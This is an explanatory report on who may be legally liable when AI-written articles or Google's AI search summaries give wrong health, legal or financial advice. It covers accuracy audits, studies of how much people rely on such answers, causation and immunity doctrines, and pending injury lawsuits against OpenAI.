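# Liability for inaccurate AI-written health, legal and financial advice found through search

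## How AI-written advice reaches a searcher and who takes part

Liability for inaccurate AI-written advice is the legal responsibility a company may bear when a language model, a program that composes text, produces wrong information about health, money or the law, and someone who found it through a search engine is harmed. The company might run the website, run the search engine, or make the model. Courts and legislatures developed most of the applicable law before the technology existed, for books, newspapers, faulty machines and, from the 1990s, websites that carry other people's words. Besides who should pay, there is the practical question of whether making anyone pay would reduce the amount of wrong advice searchers get.

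AI-written text reaches a searcher by two routes. The first is mass-generated articles, which a publisher (the person or company that runs a website) can produce with a model, with little or no human checking, and leave for search engines to rank. The second is an AI search summary, which Google calls an AI Overview. The search engine can retrieve some pages, have a model write an answer from them, and show that answer above the ordinary results. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) notes that even Healthline, a health site that earlier researchers rated as high in quality, now carries some AI-written articles.

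### The two-medicines example

An invented case shows how the two routes can meet. A company runs a website with forty thousand health articles. It bought a list of questions that people type into search engines, fed them to an AI writing tool, and posted everything it produced. One article wrongly states that a common blood thinner and a common painkiller are safe to take together. The combination can cause internal bleeding. Nobody with medical training read the article before it was posted.

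A man who takes the blood thinner hurts his back and types the question into a search engine. A summary at the top of the results repeats the statement and links to the article. He takes both medicines for a week and ends up in hospital with a bleeding stomach.

Nobody in this story lied or wished him harm. The false sentence came out of a process that usually produces true ones.

### Why a model can write a fluent falsehood

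A language model is trained on an enormous collection of text to predict the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). After each prediction, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the word that actually came next a little more probable. To write, the trained model takes an instruction, calculates a probability for every possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Google said in advice covered by MediaPost's *Google Urges Fact Checking For Anyone Publishing Content Using Generative AI* (2026) that generative models "do not retrieve facts, but predict a likely sequence of words".

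A language model can predict grammar and tone easily because every page of its training text has examples of them, but a particular fact may appear on only a few pages or none. A model trained on little information about combining a particular blood thinner and painkiller can wrongly write "yes, you can take these together", in the calm tone of a pharmacy leaflet, because the web has many sentences like it. People in the field call this kind of error a hallucination. The reader cannot recognize it from the wording, because the model produces it by the same process as the correct sentences around it.

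Developers use further training to reduce this tendency. Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) describes training AI Mode, the conversational version of its search, by rewarding the model for statements that are more likely to be accurate and that its source material supports. The other main remedy is to give the model relevant pages before it writes, which is how search summaries work.

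### How a search engine writes a summary

Google's AI Overviews use a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes an answer from retrieved web pages. *Google Explains How Links Are Selected & Shown In AI Overviews* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes Google's account of the steps. The search engine first ranks pages from its index, the catalogue it builds by crawling the web, and checks that they are relevant to the query. It then passes snippets from those pages to the model. The model may also run related searches, which Google calls query fan-out. In a guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone asking how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might also search for the best herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The model writes an answer from all this material, then cites and links to pages that support it. Other systems then determine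 which links to display and where.

Two details of this account matter for the injured man. The model works from snippets, so a warning further down a page may never reach it. Google also describes the links as being added after the text is written. A link beside a sentence is therefore a claim that the page supports the sentence, and that claim can be false. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) found that the cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the statements checked. The degree to which cited pages support an answer's statements is called grounding.

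A well-grounded answer can still be false. In the two-medicines case, the summary matches its source perfectly, but the source is wrong. A summary can also misstate a correct source. Google concedes that its systems may "misinterpret web content or miss context", so a page correctly saying the medicines are safe together only under a doctor's supervision could yield a summary without that condition. Sometimes the model adds advice that no cited page contains. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) describes a parent who asks whether to call a doctor after her child has bumped its head. The summary included an instruction to keep the child awake, which appeared in none of the cited pages.

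The web has little good information on some rare questions, a situation Google calls a "data void". In its May 2024 post *AI Overviews*, Google described a summary that had repeated material from a satirical page because little else on the web addressed the question. The company says it has since limited summaries on such searches, and that it sets a higher bar for sources on "Your Money or Your Life" (YMYL) topics, which include health. A search about an unusual pair of medicines could still meet a data void, where the only page that answers the exact question is a mass-generated article.

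The sources cited in a summary also differ partly from the ordinary results below it. Xu and colleagues found that 29.8% of the websites cited in summaries did not appear among the first-page results for the same search. Agnoli and colleagues, who looked only at health questions, found that summaries cited 44.4% of the top five ordinary results. Query fan-out probably explains part of the difference, since the extra searches bring in extra pages. The search engine makes a second selection of sources for the summary, and the searcher sees only the outcome.

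Of the 3,481 summaries that Agnoli and colleagues collected, 327 cited no sources. Citations were missing from 17.6% of summaries on high-risk questions, where a poor answer would do more damage, compared with 6.4% on low-risk ones.

### How many people see the summaries

AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users and AI Mode has more than one billion, according to Google's June 2026 post *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*. In March 2025, Google put the figure for AI Overviews at just over one billion. Google has since combined the two products into a single search experience, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2026.

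Those totals count everyone who uses the feature, however often. How often a search produces a summary depends heavily on how the person phrases it. Xu and colleagues sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and got a summary for 13.7% of them. The share was 64.7% for searches phrased as questions and 9.5% for the rest. Hu and colleagues got summaries for 84% of searches about baby care and pregnancy. In September 2026, Agnoli and colleagues submitted 3,611 health questions, many long and detailed, and got summaries for 96.4%.

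None of these samples is representative of all the health questions people ask, and Google does not publish its criteria for showing a summary. But a person who types a full question about a medicine, as the man with the bad back did, should expect to see a summary. Xu and colleagues add that inexperienced searchers may be the most exposed, because they are more likely to type a natural question than a string of keywords.

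### The parties, what they control and what they earn

Several businesses stand between the model and the reader. The term "tool-maker" covers both the developer of a model and the vendor of a writing product built on it, though the two do different work.

| Party | What it controls | What it earns |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | How the model behaves, and the terms on which others may use it | Fees from businesses, largely by volume of text |
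| Writing-tool vendor | The templates, instructions and checks around the model | Typically subscriptions |
| Publisher | Which topics to cover, whether anyone checks a page, when to correct or delete it | Advertising, and often commission on sales |
| Search engine | Ranking, whether a summary appears, and the system that writes it | Advertising |
| Advertiser | Its own advertisements and where it spends its budget | Sales to the people who click |
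| Reader | The question, and whether to check the answer elsewhere | Nothing, but the answer is free |

The publisher has the most direct control over a mass-generated article. It chose to publish on drug interactions, and a pharmacist could have caught the error in a few minutes. Google now tells website owners to "manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before it goes online, according to *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* (Schwartz, 2026). But paying pharmacists to review forty thousand articles would be expensive, and avoiding that expense is much of the reason for generating articles in bulk.

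A publisher has far less say over the summary. In June 2026 Google began testing a switch that lets site owners keep their pages out of AI features, starting with a group of sites in the UK. A site that opts out gets no traffic from those features, but Google promises not to penalize it in the ordinary results. The switch does not let publishers edit what the model writes from their pages.

According to Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, readers cannot turn off AI Overviews, but after a search they can select a "Web" filter that shows only text links. The page also warns that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and advises people to check important information in more than one place.

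Most of the money comes from advertising. Google's revenue from search and related advertising reached $63.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 12% from a year earlier (Huamani, 2026, *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*). Advertisers commonly pay per click. The company's accounts showed that paid clicks had risen 8% and the price per click 4% (Rijo, 2026, *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*).

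Publishers also rely largely on advertising income, which depends on visitors. Xu and colleagues found that at least 50.6% of the pages cited in summaries carry display advertisements, so a reader who stops at the summary costs many of those publishers income. They also cite a randomized field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 38%. Google's own advertisements stay on the page, sometimes above the summary. Google's Pichai (2026) said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI features in search send billions of clicks to websites every week, but publishers might have received even more without the summaries. A publisher that earns less from each page also has less to spend on checking it.

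Model developers sell to businesses of every kind, and health websites are a small part of their business. Google's models process about 22 billion tokens a minute for outside developers and other customers who connect to them directly, according to Pichai. At that volume, no one at the developer sees the request for an article on two medicines or the article itself.

One company can hold several of these positions. Google runs the search engine and develops Gemini, the family of models behind its summaries. It also sells other businesses access to those models and places advertisements on partner websites. If the health site in the example had used a writing tool built on Gemini and carried advertisements from Google, Google would have earned something at nearly every step between the false sentence and the hospital. No payment along the way depended directly on whether the sentence was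 true. A publisher or search engine that is often wrong may lose its audience in time, but readers who never discover an error won't leave because of it.

### Whom the injured man could sue, and for what

The obvious defendant is the publisher, which put the statement online. The searcher could also sue the search engine, both for ranking and linking to the article and for showing a summary that its own model had written. Other possible defendants are the vendor of the writing tool and the developer of the model behind it. An advertiser whose banner appeared beside the article is a much less likely target, unless it contributed to the text or made a false claim of its own. The searcher may well sue several of them together, and each will have reason to blame the others.

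His claim against the publisher would probably be for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care towards someone who was owed it. He would argue that a careful health publisher has a qualified person read a page about drug interactions. The publisher would reply that it owed no such care to a stranger who came across its website.

The searcher might sue the AI tool's maker under strict product liability. This rule makes the manufacturer of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, even if the manufacturer was not careless, as when a new ladder snaps under a person of ordinary weight. The searcher would first have to persuade a court that a language model, or its output, is a product as a ladder is.

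If he wins, he will want damages, which is money a court orders a defendant to pay to make up for a loss. His losses are the hospital bill, lost wages and pain. A court can also grant an injunction, which is an order to do something or stop doing it, such as an order to remove the false statement from the summary. An injunction would not compensate him, but it may protect others who search for the same thing.

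Some defendants may avoid liability without any argument about care or defects because they have an immunity, a rule that defeats a claim even if everything the injured person alleges is true. Immunities matter most to intermediaries, the services that carry or link to what others have written. In the United States the main one is Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. A search engine that only links to the article easily fits that description. It is much harder to say whether it still does once its own model has put the false statement into a new sentence.

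## How often AI-written articles and search summaries are wrong

In the two-medicines example, the article and the summary both contained a false statement. AI-written advice can also fail without containing anything false. Researchers often count different things as errors, so published figures for Google's summaries range from 11% to 89%.

### Four kinds of fault

The simplest fault is a false statement. For example, some drugs can build up to toxic levels within days, so advice to check a patient's blood every two weeks would be false and dangerous for those drugs.

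An AI summary can leave readers unaware of a risk by omitting a warning. Hu and colleagues asked Google which side pregnant women should sleep on. The AI summary recommended the left side, for better blood flow. A website extract on the same results page gave the same advice but also linked the other positions to stillbirth. A woman who read only the summary would have had less reason to take the advice seriously.

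A citation can also fail to support the statement beside it, as with the advice to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. Such a statement may still be true, but a reader who follows the link can't confirm it.

An incomplete answer leaves out something the reader needs. The technology news site UKTN (2025) reported that the British consumer group Which? found AI tools explaining legal and financial rules without mentioning that some rules differ between parts of the UK. A tenant in Scotland could follow an accurate account of English law and still lose a dispute. A missing warning is also a kind of incompleteness, but it belongs in a separate category because leaving out a risk can injure someone directly.

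### How much of the web AI now writes

The largest recent estimate comes from *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* by Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), who sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They estimated that 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022 and has grown by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. No software identifies AI text reliably, so the researchers estimated the error rates of their two detectors, partly by running them on pages older than ChatGPT, and corrected the total.

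The share was 33% on English-language pages and 30% on .com addresses, but about 6% on American government and university sites. It was higher on sites that few others link to (27.5%) than on the most heavily linked ones (11.6%).

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, reported a much lower figure, with significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They used the same archive and one of the same detectors but did not adjust the detector's raw count for the AI text it misses, which probably explains much of the gap.

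Both totals include pages that people wrote long before ChatGPT. Among pages published since its release in November 2022, Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI in more than a third. That figure is less reliable, because only 10% to 15% of the pages carried a publication date and, as Pew Research Center acknowledges, those pages are not a random sample. The marketing agency Graphite looked only at new articles, blog posts and list-style pieces. It found that about half were written mainly by AI, a share that has held steady for more than a year, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

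None of these researchers checked whether the text was correct. If a pharmacist writes an accurate page and has a model polish it, Visokay and colleagues would aim to count it along with a page that nobody read before it went online.

### How often AI-written pages rank in search

Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* examined the first two pages of Google results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. AI had generated 14% of the articles there and 7% of those in first place. When AI-generated and human-written pages appeared for the same search term, the human-written ones tended to rank higher. Graphite's detector wrongly flags about 4% of human-written articles, so the true shares may be lower, especially for first place.

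Bing seems to have been less selective. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) sampled 15 pages from each website to judge whether the site's prose was mostly AI-written. The study ran 10,000 how-to questions through Bing between February and August 2025. Of the sites it could classify, 13.6% were mostly AI-written, and at least one such site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8% of the questions. These sites ranked barely lower than others, at a median position of 12 compared with 11.

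The Bing figures are probably too low, because the free detector that He and Govindan used often misses text from the newest models. In September 2026 they built 67 test sites with a commercial AI website builder, and their method recognized none of them.

Some of the sites closely resemble the publisher in the two-medicines example. He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared one Google advertising account and together held more than 290,000 posts on subjects such as recipes and home life. Each site credited all its articles to one invented author with an AI-generated portrait. Another address, HackySackGame.com, once led to an empty placeholder page and later carried advice about injuries.

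Google, at least, usually ranks established sites first for common questions, so AI-written articles probably matter most in data voids, which are searches that turn up little reliable information.

### What is known about errors in articles

The best-known count of errors in AI-written articles comes from CNET, an American technology site that began using an AI tool in November 2022 to write explainers on personal finance. After the news site Futurism drew attention to the articles in January 2023, CNET reviewed all 77 and issued corrections on 41, or 53%. One article gave the first-year earnings on $10,000 in a savings account paying 3% as $10,300 instead of $300. The errors were published even though CNET had said that its editors checked the articles first. Many of the corrections were minor, however, and the 53% includes every article with at least one error of any size.

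The following month *Men's Journal*, a lifestyle magazine whose publisher had also promised human fact-checking, ran an AI-written article on low testosterone. Futurism showed it to Bradley Anawalt, chief of medicine at the University of Washington Medical Center, who identified 18 errors. The magazine then revised the article.

Both cases involved models that are now several generations old. They show that a reputable publisher can publish wrong financial and medical advice this way, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens now. Nobody appears to have published an error rate for health, legal or financial articles written with current models. A useful study would have to pay specialists to check every statement in a random sample of such articles. It would also need human-written articles for comparison, since those contain mistakes too.

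Search summaries are easier to study, because a researcher can collect thousands of them from one company in a few days.

### The Northwestern audit of health summaries

The most detailed test of accuracy so far is the audit by Agnoli and colleagues at Northwestern University. Its 3,611 questions came from HealthBench, which OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, created to test how well models handle realistic conversations about health. Each question has a rubric, written by physicians, that adds points for content a good answer should include and deducts points for content it should avoid. A typical rubric in the audit had 12 items, and about 30% of all items described content to avoid.

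One HealthBench rubric deducts eight points for advising a double dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, after a missed one. Suppose it also offered 12 points for good content. A summary that earned six of those points but recommended the double dose would score −2 out of 12, or −17%. Without that error, it would score 50%. A low score can reflect dangerous advice, missing content or both.

Physicians wrote the rubrics, but they did not grade the summaries. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model released in 2025, did that.

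| What the audit measured | Summaries assessed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on all rubric items | 3,474 | 38.2% of available points |
| Score on accuracy items | 3,016 | 54.2% of available points |
| Score on completeness items | 2,922 | 21.6% of available points |
| Passed a general check for factual errors | 861 | 93.4% |
| Contained a specific inaccurate or harmful claim that physicians had listed | 2,065 | 22.2% |
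| Recommended care with appropriate urgency in an emergency | 413 | 94.9% |

Google lost most of its points for omissions, so its overall score of 38.2% does not mean that 62% of what it told people was wrong. Even on the accuracy items, missing content accounted for 89% of the points lost and stated errors for 11%.

The 22.2% figure is more worrying. It covers only questions for which the physicians had named a particular mistake in advance, and it amounts to roughly 460 summaries, or 13% of all those graded. The rubrics for the other summaries listed no such mistake, so the grader could have missed errors in them. The general check was a weak substitute, since 28% of the summaries that passed it still contained one of the specific claims that physicians had warned against.

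The rate also varied with the type of question. It was 35% where a safe answer needed a lot of detail and 13% for emergencies. The lower rate for emergencies is somewhat reassuring, because people describing an emergency have the least time to check, but about one in 20 emergency summaries failed to recommend care urgently enough.

### How far to trust those scores

HealthBench questions are longer than most searches. The median was 31 words, and some were entire conversations that Agnoli and colleagues joined into a single query. To check whether this distorted the results, they repeated the analysis on 1,714 single questions of 44 words or fewer. The combined score for accuracy and completeness was 39.6%, compared with 39.3% for the full set. Length alone does not explain the poor results, although 44 words is still long for a search.

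The completeness score is probably too strict. Physicians wrote the rubrics with chatbot answers in mind, which tend to be longer than search summaries. The summaries in the audit averaged 283 words. A short answer can be useful even if it omits half of what a physician would like to see.

The use of a model as grader is a bigger source of uncertainty. In a check on 3,000 chatbot answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with one another. But that check covered only 34 general criteria that apply to many questions, while about 85% of the rubric items in the audit were specific to a single question.

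Agnoli and colleagues also did not grade the ordinary search results against the same rubrics, so nobody knows whether a person who ignored the summary and read the top few links would have found better advice. OpenAI chose the questions to test models, not to represent what the public asks, so the 22.2% figure should not be extrapolated to Google's billions of users. The audit supports the narrower conclusion that, on realistic and fairly detailed health questions, Google's summaries often omit important content and regularly include mistakes that a doctor could have predicted.

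### Citations and accuracy

Agnoli and colleagues also used a program called HallOumi to check whether sources supported the statements in the summaries. About half of the 24,060 statements had a citation that the program could check. Another 20.8% were factual claims with no citation, and the rest were mostly headings and conversational text.

HallOumi judged that the cited pages supported 47.1% of the statements it could check. The researchers then had people judge 100 statements by hand and found that the program was too strict. It recognized 76.1% of the supported statements (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of the unsupported ones (its specificity). A standard formula uses those two rates to correct the total:

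corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. The estimate is rough because only 100 statements were checked by hand, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 45% to 69%.

Even at the upper end, nearly a third of the cited statements would lack support, compared with the 11% that Xu and colleagues found. Their searches were for trending topics, which were mostly simpler than a detailed medical question, and they used a different model to check the statements. Agnoli and colleagues also applied a strict rule. They counted a statement as supported only if the page cited for that statement backed it up, and ignored support from pages cited elsewhere in the same summary.

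Summaries supported by their citations scored no better on the physicians' rubrics than summaries that were not, and the 320 graded summaries with no sources scored about the same as the rest (40.4% compared with 39.2%). For the shorter questions, the researchers found only a very weak link between grounding and accuracy.

The audit offers three possible explanations but can't establish which is right. The web pages may be out of date, in which case copying them faithfully would not help. The model may answer largely from what it learned in training. Or the system may write the answer first and look for matching pages afterwards, which would fit Google's description of adding links after the text. In any of these cases, links under a health summary are little evidence that the advice is correct, and a rule that only required search engines to cite their sources would probably do little to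 improve accuracy.

### Baby care and pregnancy

In April 2025, Hu and colleagues sent Google 1,508 questions about baby care and pregnancy. When a search returned both an AI summary and a featured snippet, an older Google feature that shows an extract from a single web page, they compared the two. They did not check the answers against medical evidence.

This happened 322 times, and the two answers were inconsistent in about a third of cases. People who read only the text that Google highlights would have seen inconsistencies in 41% of cases. Most of the inconsistencies were differences in numbers, such as whether baby acne clears up within weeks or months. Only 1.8% of the pairs contradicted each other outright.

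One of those contradictions concerned feta cheese. Feta made from unpasteurized milk can carry listeria, a bacterium that can cause miscarriage. The snippet listed feta among foods that are safe in pregnancy, while the AI summary warned that it could be unsafe. The AI summary was more cautious here, so the inconsistency rate can't serve as an error rate for AI summaries. It does show that a parent may see two confident, conflicting answers on one page with no indication of which to believe.

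Hu and colleagues' other main finding was that 89% of the summaries contained no advice to consult a doctor or other professional. Featured snippets included such advice even less often. Many of the questions may not have called for it (a parent asking when babies can start eating cereal, for example), and Hu and colleagues accept that there is no agreed standard for which questions do. The contrast with the emergency questions in the Northwestern audit suggests that Google's summaries usually include such advice when a question describes an emergency and rarely do otherwise, though the two audits were 17 months apart and the underlying model changed in the meantime.

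Hu and colleagues also found 157 summaries that Google had generated but hidden from users, though the text was still in the results page's code. About 16% of the hidden summaries had little relevance to the question, compared with about 1% of the visible ones, and they often included anti-abortion or anti-vaccination material. Google was evidently screening out some bad answers after generating them, so any error rate for visible summaries covers only those that passed the screening.

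### Whether summaries use worse sources

The two audits seem to conflict on the quality of the pages that summaries cite. Agnoli and colleagues found that, compared with ordinary search results, summaries relied somewhat more on commercial health publishers, such as WebMD and Healthline, and less on hospitals and public health services. The Cleveland Clinic, a large American hospital system, supplied 8.0% of the ordinary results but 4.7% of the summaries' citations. Britain's National Health Service supplied 3.1% and 1.5%. The cited pages also scored slightly lower on four of six standard tests of a health page's credibility, such as whether it discloses who paid for it.

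Hu and colleagues, by contrast, found that search summaries used better sources than ordinary links on some measures. Health websites made up 66% of the sources in summaries and 50% of the ordinary links. Among the most frequently linked sites, they rated 35% of the ordinary links as low in credibility, mainly social media and shops, compared with 17% of the links in summaries.

The audits probably disagree largely because they compared the summaries' sources with different sets of links. Hu and colleagues counted all the ordinary links on the page, about 12% of which were to discussion sites, almost entirely Reddit. Agnoli and colleagues looked only at the top five results and had to exclude Reddit because their software could not read it properly. The summaries' sources look good compared with the full page of results, but slightly worse than the few links Google ranks highest. Neither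 audit supports the idea that bad advice in summaries comes mainly from bad websites.

### The Guardian's liver and cancer searches

In January 2026, the Guardian's *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* reported that a Google AI summary had wrongly advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. These patients often lose weight and need plenty of calories to withstand chemotherapy or surgery. Anna Jewell of the charity Pancreatic Cancer UK called the advice "completely incorrect", according to Tom's Guide's *'We work to make broad improvements'*.

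The newspaper also searched for the normal range for liver blood tests. The summary gave many numbers with little context and didn't account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. The numbers might have been right for some patients, but a person with serious liver disease could have compared their results with the wrong range, decided they were healthy and skipped a follow-up appointment. The liver answer was mainly incomplete, but it may have been no less dangerous than the cancer advice, which was false.

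Google defended the feature as helpful and reliable. It said many of the examples it received were incomplete screenshots, and that the summaries it could assess linked to reputable sources and recommended seeking expert advice. The links are a weak defence given what the Northwestern audit later found about citations. About a week later, the newspaper reported that Google had stopped showing summaries for two of the liver searches. Slightly reworded versions of the liver searches still produced summaries. Google declined to discuss individual removals and said it works on "broad improvements" when summaries miss context.

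The investigation can't show how common such errors are, because reporters publish the bad answers and leave out the good ones. It does show that Google can quickly switch off summaries for a particular search after someone complains, and that the same answer may still appear when the search is worded differently.

In November 2026, Liver UK announced that it had joined Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and others in an open letter, organized by the Patient Information Forum, to Britain's minister for AI (Liver UK, 2026). The signatories asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information and proper monitoring of its effect on patients.

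### Legal and financial questions

There is little research on legal and financial summaries. No study comparable to the Northwestern audit seems to have used a marking scheme set by lawyers or financial advisers to assess thousands of searches.

In a small 2025 test, the British consumer group Which? put 40 questions on money, law, health, consumer rights and travel to six AI tools, including AI Overviews, and its own experts rated the answers. DIGIT reported that AI Overviews scored 70% overall, ahead of ChatGPT at 64% and Meta's AI at 55%. The score combines accuracy with relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, so it does not mean that 70% of the answers were right.

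Which? found that, on questions both products answered, Google's AI Overviews did better than its Gemini chatbot on law and health but worse on money and consumer rights, even though both use the same family of models. This suggests that a model's good results in one product are a poor guide to how it will perform in another.

Which? found mistakes across the six tools, including a wrong figure for the ISA allowance, the most a person in the UK can put into tax-free savings accounts each year. A saver who trusted too high a figure could unknowingly break the rules. Models can easily make such errors because many web pages were correct in an earlier tax year or are correct in another country.

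Forty questions across five subjects is about eight per subject, so one wrong answer would change a subject's error rate by more than 12 percentage points. No one can yet give a reliable error rate for legal or financial summaries.

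## When a wrong answer causes an injury

Even a reliable error rate would not show how many people wrong answers injure. An error is a fault in the text, and it creates a risk if someone might act on it. An injury is harm that a particular person has suffered, such as a bleeding stomach or a lost court case. Agnoli and colleagues found that 22.2% of one group of health summaries contained a claim physicians had warned against. They were measuring errors that carry a risk, and did not follow any patients to see whether they were injured.

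Reports about AI often blur the difference between harm that could happen and harm that has happened. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a monitor that collects news of AI incidents. Its entry *Google AI Overviews Spread Harmful Health Misinformation* classes the summaries as an incident in which "the harm is realized and ongoing". The entry is based on experts' warnings about what could happen, like the warning in Health Tech World's *Google's AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026) that the pancreatic cancer advice could raise patients' risk of dying. The entry names no injured patient, and an AI system wrote the classification.

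### What a claimant has to prove

Someone who sues over wrong advice usually has to prove that they saw the text, acted on it, and ended up worse off. They also have to prove that the harm would probably not have happened without the advice, which lawyers call but-for causation. In most civil cases, "probably" means a chance above 50%. A claim for damages will normally fail without proof of all these points. The claimant must also show that the defendant owed a duty of care or sold a defective product.

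But-for causation is often the hardest part of a claim to prove. Scottish Legal News' *AI chatbot invented legal cases in taxpayer's failed appeal against HMRC* describes Marc Gunnarsson, who represented himself in a dispute with the British tax authority over £12,918 in coronavirus support payments. He cited three precedents that a chatbot had invented, and he lost. To blame the chatbot for the loss of the £12,918, he would have to show he would have won with real precedents. If he would have lost anyway, the invented precedents led to the judge's criticism of him but didn't cause the financial loss.

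### How readily people rely on AI answers

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) has the best data on what people do after seeing a search summary. Pew tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced a summary.

| What people did after a Google search | Page with a summary | Page without one |
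|---|---|---|
| Clicked on an ordinary result | 8% of visits | 15% of visits |
| Clicked on a link inside the summary | 1% of visits | – |
| Ended the browsing session | 26% of pages | 16% of pages |

Pew Research Center reran people's searches between April 7 and 17 and did not see the original results pages, so some people it counted as having seen a summary may have seen a different one or none. It also recorded at most three of each summary's sources, so it could have missed a click on a fourth. Searches with summaries also differed from those without, since full questions produce summaries more often and may need less further reading. The randomized experiment by Agarwal and Sen also found a drop in clicks, which suggests that the summaries themselves cause much of the difference.

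Pew's 1% figure shows that people rarely check a summary against its sources straight away, but not that they believe it. A person who closes the browser may have accepted the answer, ignored it or phoned a pharmacist. The figure does weaken the defence that users can check the results for themselves. Google argued this in a German case about defamatory summaries, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), but the court did not accept that checking was the users' responsibility.

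Experiments can test whether people believe AI-written answers. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), 300 people without medical expertise rated answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online healthcare platform had written some of the answers. A language model had written the rest, which physicians labelled as high or low in accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the doctors' answers from the model's, and they rated even the model's low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors'.

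Studies of legal and financial advice have similar results but test wrong advice less directly. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (2024) asked people how willing they would be to act on answers from UK lawyers and ChatGPT-4o to 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law. Participants were more willing to act on the AI's answers, even though they could tell the two sources apart. This preference is a problem only if the AI's advice is worse. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (2025), people made better investment decisions with an AI adviser that took their preferences into account than with one that did not, but they couldn't tell which was which. An investor who can't tell them apart is unlikely to notice bad advice before losing money.

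*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, a 2025 experiment, found that summaries stressing either the benefits or the harms of an issue could change what people said they intended to do, mainly among those who already trusted AI. *First Impressions*, a 2026 experiment that showed people AI summaries alongside user reviews, is more relevant to a court. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but the summary was the stronger influence about twice as often as they recognized. Some were influenced by summaries they had marked as unhelpful.

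If that result holds for health advice, a claimant's account of what persuaded them is weak evidence. An honest person may not realize how much a summary affected them, but someone seeking damages has reasons to remember relying on it more than they did. Courts would do better to look at what the person did in the hours after the search.

None of these experiments followed people making decisions about their own illness or lawsuit. They make reliance plausible in general, but a claimant still has to prove it in their own case.

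### Injuries after chatbot conversations

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the best-documented medical injury. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride, which is in table salt, from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his salt with sodium bromide, which he bought online and ate for three months. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, then began to hallucinate. His blood bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, more than 200 times the top of the normal range. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

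The injury and its physical cause are clear, but it's unclear what ChatGPT told him because his doctors had no access to the conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT a similar question, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. The doctors thought the original answer had probably been about other uses, such as cleaning, in which case it may have been accurate. The man had also studied nutrition at college and read about the dangers of salt elsewhere. He would probably never have eaten bromide without the conversation, but it's much less certain that the conversation contained an error.

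A lawsuit from May 2026 is the closest real case to the two-medicines example. According to CBS News, the parents of Sam Nelson, who died in 2025 aged 19, allege that ChatGPT told him it was safe to combine kratom, a herbal supplement, with the anti-anxiety drug Xanax. The evidence that he relied on ChatGPT is unusually good. Ars Technica's *Will I be OK?* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, Nelson had used ChatGPT as his main search engine at school and once told his mother that it "had to be right".

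But-for causation will be harder to prove. According to Gizmodo, a toxicology report found that Nelson had probably died from a mixture of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. If the alcohol and Xanax alone would have killed him, the advice about kratom did not cause his death. If he would have survived without the kratom, the advice could be one cause. OpenAI can also point out that ChatGPT had warned him about mixing drugs like Xanax with sedatives or opioids, and may argue that he would have experimented anyway.

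Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, survived and brought his own claim. According to Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), ChatGPT told him that his dizzy spells were not yet serious and that he should stay in his recliner and limit his movement. About two weeks later, he asked about a tenderness in his groin, and ChatGPT told him it was "not something dangerous". Hours later, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors said immobility was the likely cause.

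Winters has two arguments about causation. The first is that staying in the recliner caused the clots, which his doctors' opinion supports. The second is that the reassurance about his groin delayed treatment. For that, he would need to show that he would otherwise have gone to hospital and that doctors there would have caught the clot in time. His complaint also describes years of doctors dismissing his symptoms, so OpenAI could argue that he would have stayed at home whatever the chatbot told him.

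The claims by Winters and Nelson's parents are still allegations, which OpenAI can contest. More such claims are heading to trial. In February 2026 a California judge ordered several suits against OpenAI to be coordinated, in the Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), so that one court can deal with the questions they share.

### Why search summaries have so few known victims

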